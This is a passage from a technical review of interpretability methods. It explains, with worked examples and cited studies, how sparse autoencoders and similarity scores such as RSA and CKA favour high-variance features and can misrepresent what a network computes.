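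If the directions can change, the autoencoder can reduce its total loss at λ = 1 from 3.5 to 2.9 by giving each corner of the rectangle its own element. The reconstruction then preserves h, but no element represents h alone. A real dictionary couldn't do this for every combination of features, since 30 binary features have about a billion combinations.

Lampinen and colleagues infer from the training objective that sparse autoencoders may neglect weak features that matter, but they do not test this directly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes an experiment with synthetic activity made from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more frequent than others, two common types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, almost all of them for the most frequent features. The result depends on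 the type of autoencoder, because another type recovered 99.9% of the directions when all features were equally frequent.

### Very large activations

In some language models, a few activations are far larger than the rest. They help produce attention sinks, tokens that attract much of the attention from other positions. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that these activations can concentrate up to 99.9% of a layer's variance in the first principal component.

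An autoencoder can then score well while rebuilding everything else badly. If it rebuilds the first component almost perfectly, and that component has a share w₁ of the variance, then

$$\frac{\text{share unexplained outside the first component}}{\text{share unexplained overall}} \approx \frac{1}{1-w_1}$$

In the running example, an autoencoder that rebuilds e perfectly and omits h leaves 10% of the total variance unexplained but 100% of the variance outside the first component, a ratio of 10. The ratio was about 890 for Qwen-2.5-7B, where the autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained.

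The large component also distorts rankings of dictionary elements by importance. Delisle and Tan set one element at a time to zero and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. They then checked whether the 50 most important elements reappeared as similar directions in autoencoders trained from other random starting points. In five models, including GPT-2, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 did not reappear, whereas 19 to 27 would be expected not to among 50 elements chosen at random.

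The reason is that an autoencoder can rebuild one strong direction in many ways. If w is a direction perpendicular to u, the signal 3u can come from one element along u with activation 3, or from two elements along (u + w)/√2 and (u − w)/√2 with activations of about 2.1 each, because their parts along w cancel. Removing one of the two leaves 1.5 along u and adds 1.5 along w, which was never in the layer. Delisle and Tan found evidence of this effect in four models, where removing only the part of an element outside the first component did 88% to 100% as much damage as removing the whole element.

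They used autoencoders that limit the number of active elements to 64 but do not penalise activation size. This objective does not favour the single element over the pair, but a penalty on size would, because the activations add up to 3 for the single element and about 4.2 for the pair. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty for GPT-2, 94.9% of the top 50 reappeared, compared with 6.4% before, while sparsity and reconstruction error each changed by under 1%.

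Their main remedy is to subtract the first component before training the autoencoder and add it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, this raised the share that reappeared from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% and reduced the error outside the first component by up to 33.9%. For an existing dictionary, excluding the elements aligned with the first component from the ranking worked about as well.

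These corrections make the top of the ranking more reproducible, but even after them only 44% to 68% of all dictionary elements reappeared. Reproducibility also depends on how researchers remove an element. When they replaced an element's activation in GPT-2 with another of its own nonzero values instead of zero, 83% of the top 50 elements reappeared without any correction. In Pythia-1.4B, only 27.5% did with the same method.

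The distortion does not always occur. Delisle and Tan did not find the unstable rankings in the two Gemma-2 models, where the first component accounted for 70% and 78% of the variance, or in the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, where it accounted for 11%. Some published dictionaries largely avoid the misleading reconstruction scores because their developers normalised the activity first.

### Strong directions and readable elements

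A dictionary can also assign many elements to a direction with no measurable function, so the number of elements is a poor measure of a direction's importance. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, examined the direction of greatest variance at one site in GPT-2. They replaced the activity along it with values from other inputs and found no functional effect, except at the first token position. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that a standard dictionary assigned 593 elements to that direction, while a dictionary trained on the model's output assigned two.

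A component that accounts for little variance can have a large effect on a model's output. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports an experiment that split a language model's representation of a concept into two parts. One part, built from directions that the model's output was sensitive to, accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance. Swapping it for the corresponding part of another concept put that other concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the much larger remainder. The models are proprietary, so the result is difficult to check.

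Elements that people can describe may also explain only a minority of the variance. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) gave GPT-2 sentences such as "When Mary and Tom arrived, Tom gave a book to", which the model should continue with "Mary". An autoencoder trained on one layer's activity at the last token explained 99.7% of the variance. The fifteen elements that Munigety interpreted as representing particular names explained 30.7%. The rest of the variance may reflect the place, the object or the sentence structure, or information about names in a less obvious form.

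The share of variance doesn't measure how much the answer depends on those fifteen elements. The model was still correct on 98% of prompts with all of them removed, so it doesn't need them to perform the task. But this test is less drastic than it sounds, because most of the fifteen removals were irrelevant to any one prompt. Removing the element associated with one answer had almost no effect on prompts with a different answer.

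Munigety also compared how selective ten of the elements were with how much removing them weakened the correct answer. More selective elements tended to have smaller effects (a correlation of −0.56), but with only ten elements this could be due to chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed elements from Gemma-2-2B in many contexts and found that few of them changed the output in a consistent direction. This is broader evidence that a clear description of an element doesn't guarantee a predictable effect.

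Readable descriptions are also weak evidence that a dictionary has learned the model's own features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes another experiment, in which researchers kept parts of the autoencoder at or near their random starting values. Descriptions of the resulting elements predicted when they would be active almost as well as descriptions for fully trained autoencoders did, with a score of 0.87 compared with 0.90. However, the remaining parts were still trained, and random directions performed much worse on a task that required precise control of the model's answer.

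### Training a dictionary on the model's output

Braun and colleagues propose training the autoencoder to preserve what the model does instead of the activity itself. They insert the reconstruction into the model, run the remaining layers without changing their weights, and compare the resulting predictions with the original ones. The objective becomes

$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \phi \sum_i |z_i|$$

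Here y is the original model's next-token probabilities, ŷ is those probabilities after the replacement, and φ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical.

In the running example, the last step multiplies the component along u by 1/3 and the component along v by 1. Omitting either feature therefore produces the same squared error in the outputs. But the sparsity penalty still applies to the activations inside the autoencoder, where e needs an activation of 3 and h only 1. Using squared error in the outputs as a simple substitute for KL, and the same four elements as before, the features drop out at these penalties:

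| What the autoencoder has to reproduce | λ at which e drops out | λ at which h drops out |
|---|---|---|
| The layer's activity | 6 | 2 |
| The outputs | 2/3 | 2 |

Training on the output removes e's advantage in the reconstruction error, but the remaining penalty now favours h, so two features with equal roles can still be treated unequally.

In GPT-2, output training gave much more compact dictionaries. Braun and colleagues compared three autoencoders that caused similar increases in the model's prediction error:

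| Training objective | Active elements per token | Elements in use | Increase in prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the layer's activity | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Match the output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Match the output and the activity in later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

Neither a larger dictionary nor twice as much training data noticeably improved the standard autoencoder. This is good evidence that some of the activity it reconstructs contributes little to the model's predictions. In automated tests, the elements of the autoencoder trained on both the output and later layers were at least as easy to interpret as those of the standard autoencoder.

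Training a sparse autoencoder only to match the model's output has a serious weakness, because its reconstruction can produce the right output through different computations in later layers. Activity in those layers differed much more from the original than with a standard autoencoder, and the learned directions varied considerably between random initializations. A learned direction could therefore help reproduce the output without corresponding to anything the original model uses.

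To prevent this, Braun and colleagues added a term that matches activity in later layers to the original. This brought activity in those layers much closer to the original and made the elements more consistent. But this term too is a squared error in activity, so it can reintroduce a preference for strong features in those layers. The two output-based methods also took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train, and Braun and colleagues tested them only on GPT-2 and a model with one million parameters.

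The features found by output training also depend on the training text. A feature that matters only in rare or difficult cases has little effect on the average prediction error, so the autoencoder may omit it even when the model relies on it in those cases.

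## How strong features dominate similarity scores

Researchers often compare two systems, such as two networks or a network and a brain area, by checking whether inputs that produce similar activity in one also do so in the other. Two of the most common methods are representational similarity analysis (RSA), introduced by neuroscientists in 2008, and centred kernel alignment (CKA), popular in machine learning. Both build a table for each system of how similar its activity is for every pair of inputs, then measure how well the two tables agree. A feature that explains most of a layer's variance also produces most of the differences within that layer's table, so it can determine the score almost by itself.

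### How RSA works

Comparing activity directly requires knowing which unit in one system corresponds to which unit or neuron in the other. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013) point out in *Representational geometry* that tables of distances avoid this problem, because each table has one row and one column per input, however many units the system has.

The calculation has three steps:

1. Give both systems the same n inputs and record the patterns of activity, x₁ to xₙ in one system and y₁ to yₙ in the other.
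2. Within each system, measure the distance d between the patterns for every pair of inputs.
3. Correlate the two lists of distances, counting each pair once.

$$\mathrm{RSA} = \mathrm{corr}_{\,i<j}\big(d(x_i, x_j),\; d(y_i, y_j)\big)$$

Researchers choose which distance and which correlation to use. Common distances are the Euclidean distance, its square, and the cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two patterns. The correlation may be Pearson's, which uses the distances themselves, or Spearman's, which uses only their ranks.

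### How CKA works

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, adapted CKA from earlier statistics to compare layers of neural networks. The linear version, which most researchers use, replaces distances with inner products. Let X be a matrix with one row per input and one column per unit, after subtracting each unit's average, and let Y be the same for the other system. Then

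$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}}=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\;\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ are the tables of inner products, and ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The second form gives the same number from the covariances between units. Its numerator sums the squared covariances between every unit in one layer and every unit in the other.

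The score runs from 0 to 1. Rotating a layer's activity or multiplying it by a constant leaves the score unchanged, but stretching one direction more than another changes it. Because the formula squares the covariances, a feature with nine times the variance of another contributes 81 times as much to the sum under its layer's square root.

### Scores for the running example

The layer in the running example has activity 3e·u + 1h·v. We can compare it with two other layers, one with activity e from a network that computes only e, and one with activity h from a network that computes only h. The inputs are the four combinations of e and h.

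For CKA, the two-feature layer has variances of 9 and 1, so its term in the denominator is √(9² + 1²) = 9.06 after dividing by the number of inputs. The term for each single-feature layer is 1. The e-only layer has a covariance of 3 with the component along u and 0 with the component along v, and the h-only layer has covariances of 0 and 1. The scores are therefore

$$\frac{3^2}{9.06}=0.994 \quad\text{for } e, \qquad \frac{1^2}{9.06}=0.110 \quad\text{for } h$$

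For RSA with squared Euclidean distances, the four inputs form six pairs:

| The two inputs differ in | Pairs | Distance, both features | Distance, only e | Distance, only h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| e | 2 | 36 | 4 | 0 |
| e and h | 2 | 40 | 4 | 4 |

The average distance is 26.7 in the two-feature layer and 2.67 in each of the others. Pearson's correlation subtracts these averages, multiplies the remainders pair by pair and adds up the products, which gives 181.3 for the e-only layer and −74.7 for the h-only layer. Dividing by the square roots of the two sums of squared remainders (39.5 × 4.62 ≈ 182.3 in both cases) gives correlations of 0.995 and −0.41.

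The negative score is partly due to having so few inputs. With one input per combination, two inputs that share a value of e always differ in h, so even the e-only and h-only layers have a correlation of −0.5 with each other. With many inputs per combination, the RSA scores would approach 0.994 and 0.110, the same as the CKA scores. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) notes more generally that a centred version of RSA is equivalent to CKA.

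Someone who saw only these scores would probably conclude that the network computes e and has little or nothing to do with h. In fact it reports both without error. The scores can also put networks in the wrong order. Take a third network that computes both features and gives each a variance of 1:

| Network compared with the two-feature network | CKA | RSA |
|---|---|---|
| Computes only e | 0.994 | 0.995 |
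| Computes only h | 0.110 | −0.41 |
| Computes e and h with equal variance | 0.781 | 0.59 |

By either score, the network that cannot report h at all is a closer match than the one that does exactly the same job.

Copying units can also change the scores. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) lists duplication, redundant features and unequal scaling among the things that affect both RSA and CKA. If the two-feature layer had nine identical units carrying h instead of one, its CKA with the h-only network would rise from 0.11 to 0.71, although the extra units would add no information.

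### Networks trained on easy and hard features

Trained networks show the same pattern. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained multilayer perceptrons on 32 binary inputs. Half of the inputs determined an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract, and the other half determined a hard feature based on XOR. Some networks learned to report both features. Others learned a single label, which matched the easy feature perfectly in one condition. In another, the easy feature carried no information about the label, and the hard feature predicted it 90% of the time.

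Hermann and Lampinen used RSA to compare the last hidden layers of five networks per condition. Networks trained to report both the easy and the hard feature closely resembled those trained on the easy label alone. Networks that had to rely on the hard feature were much less similar to one another than the easy-label networks were. Part of this difference may come from the labels, because only the hard-feature networks were trained on labels that were wrong 10% of the time.

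They found a similar difference in image classifiers trained to recognise shape, texture or colour. Pairs of networks trained on shape had an average similarity of 0.624. Pairs trained on texture, which was harder to learn, averaged 0.408, well below the 0.619 for pairs of untrained networks. RSA was still informative, since networks trained on the same property were much more alike than networks trained on different ones. But the meaning of a score depended on the property, so 0.4 could be a good match for texture and a poor one for shape.

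Lampinen and colleagues later made a fuller comparison by training multilayer perceptrons on many pairs of features, ranging from single inputs to parities. They trained five networks for each pair and computed RSA between all of them. Two networks that both computed parities scored as less similar to each other than each did to a network that computed only single inputs. If the scores reflected what the networks computed, networks trained on the same pair would have been the most similar, followed by networks with one feature in common.

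In a version of the experiment described by Lampinen and colleagues (2025), the easy and hard features depended on the same inputs. The networks trained on several hard features again resembled the easy-feature networks more than they resembled each other, even though every hard-feature network solves the hard tasks and the easy-feature networks' representations do not.

The two layers that prepare XOR, one through "X or Y" and "not both" and the other through "X without Y" and "Y without X", give a miniature version of this result. Compare them with each other and with a layer that simply copies X, using the four possible inputs and squared Euclidean distances:

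| Layers compared | CKA | RSA |
|---|---|---|
| The two XOR layers with each other | 0.20 | −1 |
| Either XOR layer with a layer that copies X | 0.45 | 0 |
| Two layers that copy X | 1 | 1 |

The two XOR layers have low similarity to each other because most of the variance in each comes from its by-product, and the by-products are different. Both layers are more similar to the copy than to each other because each by-product is correlated with X. Hard features therefore get low similarity scores partly because they have low variance and partly because networks have more ways to compute them. Proofs for simpler networks confirm that networks computing the same function can have very different geometries.

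Lampinen and colleagues found similar results when they used cosine distance, and when they replaced Pearson's correlation with Spearman's. In the running example, all four patterns have the same length, so every cosine distance is the squared distance divided by 20, and the correlations stay at 0.995 and −0.41. Cosine distance removes differences in the length of whole patterns, but e still has three times as much influence as h on the direction in which a pattern points. Spearman's correlation, which ranks the distances, narrows the gap to 0.87 and 0, but the order stays the same.

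### High scores that miss weak features

Two systems can have a similarity score close to the maximum without sharing their weaker features. In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) gradually adjusted random noise to make it more similar to neural recordings from monkeys. As they did so, they tested whether a decoder could read the variables of the monkeys' task from the artificial data. For one set of recordings, CKA came close to 1 while the decoder still did worse than on the real recordings.

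In a simplified version with only two dimensions, the artificial data first matched the direction with the most variance as CKA rose, and matched the second direction only when the score was already very high. When Cloos and colleagues gave the two directions about the same variance, the data matched both. This is good evidence that unequal variance caused the delay in matching the second direction, because the rest of the procedure stayed the same.

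They also looked for the score at which the artificial data carried most of the task information in the recordings. This score ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1 across similarity measures applied to the same set of recordings, and it varied between sets of recordings even when the measure was the same. A CKA of 0.9 therefore has no fixed meaning. In the running example, even 0.994 isn't high enough to show that a network represents h.

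The problem also affects researchers who use RSA to test for a particular feature. *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026) tested how often RSA detected individual dimensions of everyday objects in noisy data. The dimensions with the most variance were broad ones, such as whether something is related to food or animals, while those with the least included being fluffy or orange. RSA was much less likely to detect low-variance dimensions because they had little effect on the full table of similarities.

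A strong feature can dominate the similarity score even if neither system uses it. Suppose two networks have activity 3e·u + 1h₁·v and 3e·u + 1h₂·v, where e is a shared feature, h₁ and h₂ are independent features, and each network outputs only its own h. Their outputs are independent, but their CKA is 81/82, or 0.988. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) ran simulations with the same structure, holding two systems' agreement on the task constant while adding shared fluctuations irrelevant to the task. These fluctuations soon outweighed the task-relevant agreement in the RSA score.

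### Different features that look alike

The choice of test inputs can also make scores misleading. Suppose e and h have the same value in 90% of the inputs instead of half. Their correlation is then 0.8, and the CKA between a network that computes only e and one that computes only h rises from 0 to 0.64, even though neither network has changed.

For RSA, the features don't even need to be directly correlated, as long as the distances are. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of one system that responds only to shininess and another that responds only to shape. If the test objects that are similarly shiny also have similar shapes, like balloons and light bulbs, the two systems will have similar tables of distances. Dujmović and colleagues call this a mimic effect.

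In an extreme demonstration, researchers first trained an image classifier on photographs from ten categories and measured the distances between the categories in its last convolutional layer. They then added a single pixel to every photograph, placing it in a different position for each category so that the distances between positions closely followed the distances between categories in the first network. Other networks trained on the altered photographs learned to rely entirely on the pixel. They classified images perfectly when it was present and were close to chance when it was missing.

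When the pixel was present, the RSA score between these networks and the normal one was about as high as the score between two normal networks. The score was much lower when the pixel positions did not follow the distances between categories, and it was low for all the pixel networks when the pixel was absent.

The same method worked with recordings from macaque visual cortex. Networks that relied on a small white patch scored as high as a network trained on ordinary photographs. In both experiments, though, Dujmović and colleagues fitted the patch positions to the system they wanted to imitate, and such a fit is unlikely to happen by accident.

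Their last experiment is more worrying for ordinary research, because they placed the pixels using only the hierarchy of the categories, without any brain data. They put animate things closer to each other than to inanimate ones, and faces closer to other faces than to bodies. The resulting networks matched human brain data as well as a network trained on natural images did, while networks with randomly placed pixels scored lower. Many visual properties follow the same hierarchy, so a high score could come from any of them. For instance, a dog's shape, colour and texture are more like a cat's than an aeroplane's. Dujmović and colleagues don't claim that this explains published results, since that would require finding the confounds in the image sets those studies used.

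### Changing CKA without changing the output

CKA can also change a lot when a network's behavior barely changes. In the running example, moving the activity for the two inputs with h = +1 further along v, away from the activity for the inputs with h = −1, leaves the two groups separable by the same boundary. But if the gap grows from 2 to 20, the CKA between the original and altered layers falls from 1 to 0.20.

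Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out where this decline ends. If a share ρ of the inputs stays in place and the rest move further and further in one direction, CKA approaches

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert \mathbb{E}_{x\in S}[x]\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x\rVert^2}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}}$$

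S is the set of inputs that stay in place, and λᵢ is the original layer's variance along its i-th principal component. The second factor is the squared length of the average pattern in S divided by the average squared length of all the patterns. The third factor measures how many directions the variance is spread over. In the running example, half of the inputs stay, so the first factor is 1. Their average pattern has a squared length of 1, and the average squared length over all inputs is 10, so the second factor is 1/10. The limit is 1 × 1/10 × √(100/82) = 0.110.

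A single input can have the same effect. After centring, moving one input away from all the others is the same as moving all the others away from it. With 10,000 inputs, the first factor is then about 1/10,000, so one distant input can bring the score close to zero.

Davari and colleagues took a nine-layer image classifier and moved its representations of some images in a direction that kept the classes separate. The CKA similarity between the original and altered representations quickly fell to nearly 0, though a single linear classifier could still classify both with over 90% accuracy. Moving the representation of just one image also reduced CKA drastically, but it had to move much further.

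They then retrained the network to give the same outputs while changing its table of CKA scores between layers:

| Goal of the retraining | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original network) | 85.9% |
| Make the first and last layers similar | 85.4% |
| Make all layers similar | 85.5% |
| Make all layers dissimilar | 85.4% |

They could make the table look like a Christmas tree or a carrot, with accuracy of at least 85.3%. In the network with similar layers, retraining had moved a group of images from one class far from everything else, much as the formula would suggest.

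Nobody trains networks this way in practice, and Davari and colleagues say that the changes they studied may never occur in many applications. But outliers do arise naturally. Their paper cites a study that found that a few dominant images caused the high similarity between later layers in some large networks. The very large activations that language models have at certain tokens could plausibly distort CKA in a similar way.

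High scores can be misleading too. Davari and colleagues compared a network that had learned to classify images with one that had memorised random labels and an untrained one. The networks' early layers had fairly high CKA scores, even though their filters looked very different and were not equally useful for classification.

### The case for scores that favour strong features

The scores for the running example are correct in the sense that the two-feature network and the e-only network both compute e and separate the inputs mainly by it. Lampinen and colleagues make the same point about their own networks, which look alike because they share some of their computations. But it is a mistake to conclude from two layers having the same strong features that their networks compute the same things, or to treat a low score as evidence that they don't.

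Kornblith and colleagues deliberately made CKA sensitive to scale. They argue that the scale of a direction carries information, because networks trained from different random starting weights develop similar large principal components. Distances between activity patterns, which depend mostly on those components, have also been useful for tasks such as transferring the style of one picture to another. CKA matched corresponding layers in networks trained from different starting weights, where earlier methods had failed.

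They also show that a score that ignores scale completely can fail to tell layers apart. If a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, and its patterns are linearly independent, some linear transformation can turn them into any other set of patterns. A score that no invertible linear transformation can change must then be the same for every such layer, whatever the layer computes. With fewer units, the score can tell layers apart, but it counts a match in the smallest components as much as a match in the largest. That would be right for e and h, which have equal roles, but wrong for a layer where most of the small components are noise.

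These are good reasons to take scale into account, but they don't show that weak features are unimportant. Networks would also consistently develop the same large components if they all learned the same easy features first.

According to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), little work has directly examined whether similarity scores track function. In one study of language and image models, CKA was more closely related to differences in behaviour than measures based on canonical correlation, which ignores scale. However, no measure was consistently the best across the tests.

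Another defence is that the geometry is the representation. On this view, which philosophers call holism, the content of an internal state depends on its relations to the system's other states, so two systems with the same distances represent the same things by definition. Dujmović and colleagues reply that this view leaves out what most neuroscientists want to know, such as whether a visual system recognises objects by their shape or their shininess. The geometry also depends on the inputs. The pixel networks' geometry nearly matched the normal network's on one version of the photographs but was very different on another, although the two versions differed by only one pixel in each image.

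## Networks with the same function and different representational geometry

A network's output only loosely constrains the geometry of its hidden layers. If u and v are single units in the running example, one unit carries 3e, another carries h, and the readout multiplies them by 1/3 and 1. We can replace the second unit with nine copies of itself, each with a readout weight of 1/9. The copies contribute 9 × 1/9 × h = h, so the output doesn't change for any input. But the variance of h in the layer rises from 1 to 9, the same as that of e, and each feature now has a strength of 50%.

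The output also stays the same if one multiplies the activity of the h unit by 9 and divides its readout weight by 9, or adds a unit that carries an unrelated feature g and has a readout weight of zero.

| Change to the layer | Strength of e | Strength of h | CKA with the original layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 10% | 1 |
| Nine copies of the h unit | 50% | 50% | 0.78 |
| Activity of the h unit multiplied by 9 | 10% | 90% | 0.22 |
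| Unused unit with activity 10g | 8% | 1% | 0.09 |

All four networks compute the same function, yet each altered version scores below the 0.994 of the network that computes only e.

### Linear networks

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out how far this freedom extends in linear networks with two layers of weights. Such a network has hidden activity W₁x and output W₂W₁x. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, leaves the output unchanged but can stretch or shear the hidden activity. The hidden layer may also carry input directions that are irrelevant to the task, as long as the readout cancels them.

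They divided the weights that fit the training data perfectly into four overlapping types. X is the matrix of training inputs.

| Type of solution | What it minimises besides the training error | Hidden geometry |
|---|---|---|
| General | nothing | almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares | the size of the overall map, ‖W₂W₁‖² | almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation norm | ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² | fixed by the training data |
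| Minimum weight norm | ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² | fixed by the training data |

Braun and colleagues studied a network that learned where items belong in a hierarchy. They found weights that solved the task perfectly while the hidden representations of the items formed the shape of an elephant. The inner products between these representations did not reflect the hierarchy. But in the solution with the minimum representation norm, items that were closer in the hierarchy had more similar representations.

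They similarly adjusted the weights of a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden units that classified handwritten digits. The hidden activity for 1,024 images then looked like a picture of two elephants, but the network still assigned every training image to the same class as before.

Two networks can also have the same geometry and different functions. If the readout in the running example returns e through both outputs, the network no longer outputs h, but its hidden layer is unchanged. *The Geometry of Updates* (Sweeney, 2026) proves a related result, that two tasks can have identical representations even though training on them would change the output layer in perpendicular directions.

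Braun and colleagues tested how this affects comparisons between networks by letting the weights drift randomly among solutions of each type. RSA scores involving least-squares solutions fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the two networks computed the same function. Scores between minimum-norm solutions stayed constant. However, comparing the two types of minimum-norm solution gives an imperfect score even when the function is the same, because their geometries differ.

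How well linear regression predicted one network's hidden activity from another's depended more on the type of solution than on the function the networks computed. Networks with least-squares solutions were the best predictors, even of networks that computed a different function, because their hidden activity represented irrelevant input directions as well as relevant ones.

### What makes small norms an advantage

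Real networks may have less freedom than this if something favours the minimum-norm solutions. In two-layer linear networks, Braun and colleagues ruled out generalisation and robustness to input noise as causes. Networks can perform well on new data without a task-specific geometry, and least-squares solutions with almost any geometry are equally robust to input noise.

Noise in the readout weights does more damage when the hidden activity is large, and noise in the incoming weights does more damage when the readout weights are large. With suitably scaled noise, the average extra error depends on ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖². Only the solutions with the minimum representation norm minimize this sum, so they are the most robust to such noise. In the digit classifiers, too, versions with rescaled, unused or copied units lost accuracy faster under weight noise than the original networks, although copying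 did less harm because the noise partly averaged out.

In the running example, minimizing the weight norm gives the two features equal strength. The example can be treated as a linear network that receives e and h and returns both. If the hidden unit for e has an incoming weight of a, its readout weight must be 1/a, and the sum of their squares, a² + 1/a², is smallest when a = 1. The same is true for h. Both features then have a variance of 1, and the squared weights add up to 4, compared with 11.1 in the original network and 18.2 in the one with nine copies. Strength matches computational role here because the two outputs are equally large.

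### Essential and auxiliary parts of the geometry

Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, extended the analysis to nonlinear networks with one hidden layer:

$$f(x) = \sum_j a_j\,\sigma(w_j^\top x + b_j)$$

Here w_j and b_j are the incoming weights and bias of unit j, a_j is its readout weights, and σ is the activation function. They considered a broad set of weight changes that leave the output the same for every input. These changes affect the hidden activity only by adding, duplicating or scaling features, or by reversing one of these steps. They use "feature" to mean the response of one hidden unit across inputs, which is a function of the input but usually isn't one of the features that the network outputs.

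The table of inner products between inputs then splits into two sums:

$$H^\top H = \underbrace{\sum_\ell \gamma_\ell\, f_\ell f_\ell^\top}_{\text{essential}} + \underbrace{\sum_k \gamma_k\, u_k u_k^\top}_{\text{auxiliary}}$$

H contains the hidden activity, with one column per input, and each f or u lists one unit's responses to all the inputs. The positive numbers γ depend on how many copies of a unit there are and how large its activity is.

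A ReLU unit outputs zero on one side of a boundary in the input space and increases linearly on the other. Units that share a boundary are essential if their combined effect bends the network's output there, because every version of the network in the catalogue must then have at least one unit with that boundary. They are auxiliary if their bends cancel or their readout weights are zero. In the table above, the unit carrying g is auxiliary, while copying or scaling the h unit changes its γ.

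To see how much geometry varies in practice, Theiss and colleagues trained 1,000 networks with two ReLU units on XOR. The 296 networks that reached almost zero error formed two families, which keep the same distinctions as the two encodings of XOR described earlier. The hidden layer separates 01 from 10 in one family (140 networks) and 00 from 11 in the other (156 networks). Inner products from networks in different families were nearly uncorrelated.

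These networks give the same outputs for the four XOR inputs but not for the points in between, so strictly they compute different functions. To keep the function exactly the same, Theiss and colleagues took a network from one family, added a unit from the other with a readout weight of zero, then duplicated this unit and scaled up both copies. The essential part of the modified network's geometry was still nearly uncorrelated with the other family's geometry, but the auxiliary part matched the other family's geometry almost perfectly and dominated the total. The original and modified networks therefore had identical outputs everywhere but nearly uncorrelated geometries.

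Wider networks can vary more in representational geometry while computing the same function. For a fixed reference table, such as one from brain recordings, the range of possible similarity scores grows with width up to a limit that is the same for every function. When there are fewer test images than pixels, as is usual with photographs, some versions of the network can have a correlation with the reference arbitrarily close to 1, and others arbitrarily close to −1. For P test images, this takes at most P(P − 1)/2 − 1 units beyond the minimum needed to compute the function, or 4,949 for 100 images. The result shows only that such weights exist, and nothing in ordinary training favors these extremes.

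### When strength tracks contribution

Theiss and colleagues also prove that strength can track a unit's contribution to the function. Among all the versions of a network with a given width, take the ones with the smallest sum of squared weights and biases. Under certain conditions, the auxiliary part of the geometry disappears, and each group q of essential units that share a boundary enters the geometry with a total weight of ‖β_q‖, where

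$$\beta_q = \sum_{j \in q} \lVert (w_j, b_j) \rVert\, a_j$$

The same β_q is the coefficient of the group's bend in the output, so it determines both what the group contributes to the function and how much it counts in the geometry. Other things being equal, a group's variance in the hidden layer is proportional to this coefficient. Tripling the coefficient triples that variance, but multiplies the variance the group contributes to the output by nine.

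The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer and ReLU-like activations. It doesn't cover transformers or the four-layer perceptrons in which Lampinen and colleagues found the gap between easy and hard features. It also compares only networks that the catalogued changes can turn into one another. Each of the two families of XOR solutions has its own minimum-norm geometry, so keeping the weights small doesn't make the families alike.

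The essential units must also be able to produce the linear part of the function without the auxiliary units. This excludes some very simple functions. For example, a network can output its input x unchanged by computing ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). The two bends cancel, so both units count as auxiliary, but the network can't output x without them.

Even when this condition holds, the geometry is unique only if the groups' contributions are linearly independent in a certain sense. Theiss and colleagues give the example of a tent-shaped function, which rises from zero to a peak and falls back to zero. Its three bends can come from units facing left or right with the same norm. With three to five hidden units, there are two minimum-norm geometries, and with six or more there is a continuous range of them. If one minimises hidden activity plus readout weights instead, a minimum may not exist. A unit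 that is silent on every test input adds nothing to the hidden activity, so one can keep increasing its incoming weights and shrinking its readout weights forever.

The theorem also concerns the responses of units, which can differ from the features a network outputs. One of the XOR networks has a unit for each sign of the difference between the inputs, and its weights are as small as its function allows. XOR still explains only a third of the variance in its hidden layer, as in the two-unit layers described earlier. Lampinen and colleagues report that the bias towards easy features generally persists when training penalises large weights, and this may be one reason why. Such a penalty also doesn't guarantee that training reaches the minimum.

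### Shifting a ring of tuning curves

Geometry can change even when no unit is added, copied or rescaled. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) describes four neurons that encode a direction on a circle. Their preferred directions are 90° apart. Each neuron's response is the cosine of the angle between the stimulus and the neuron's preferred direction, or zero if the cosine is negative.

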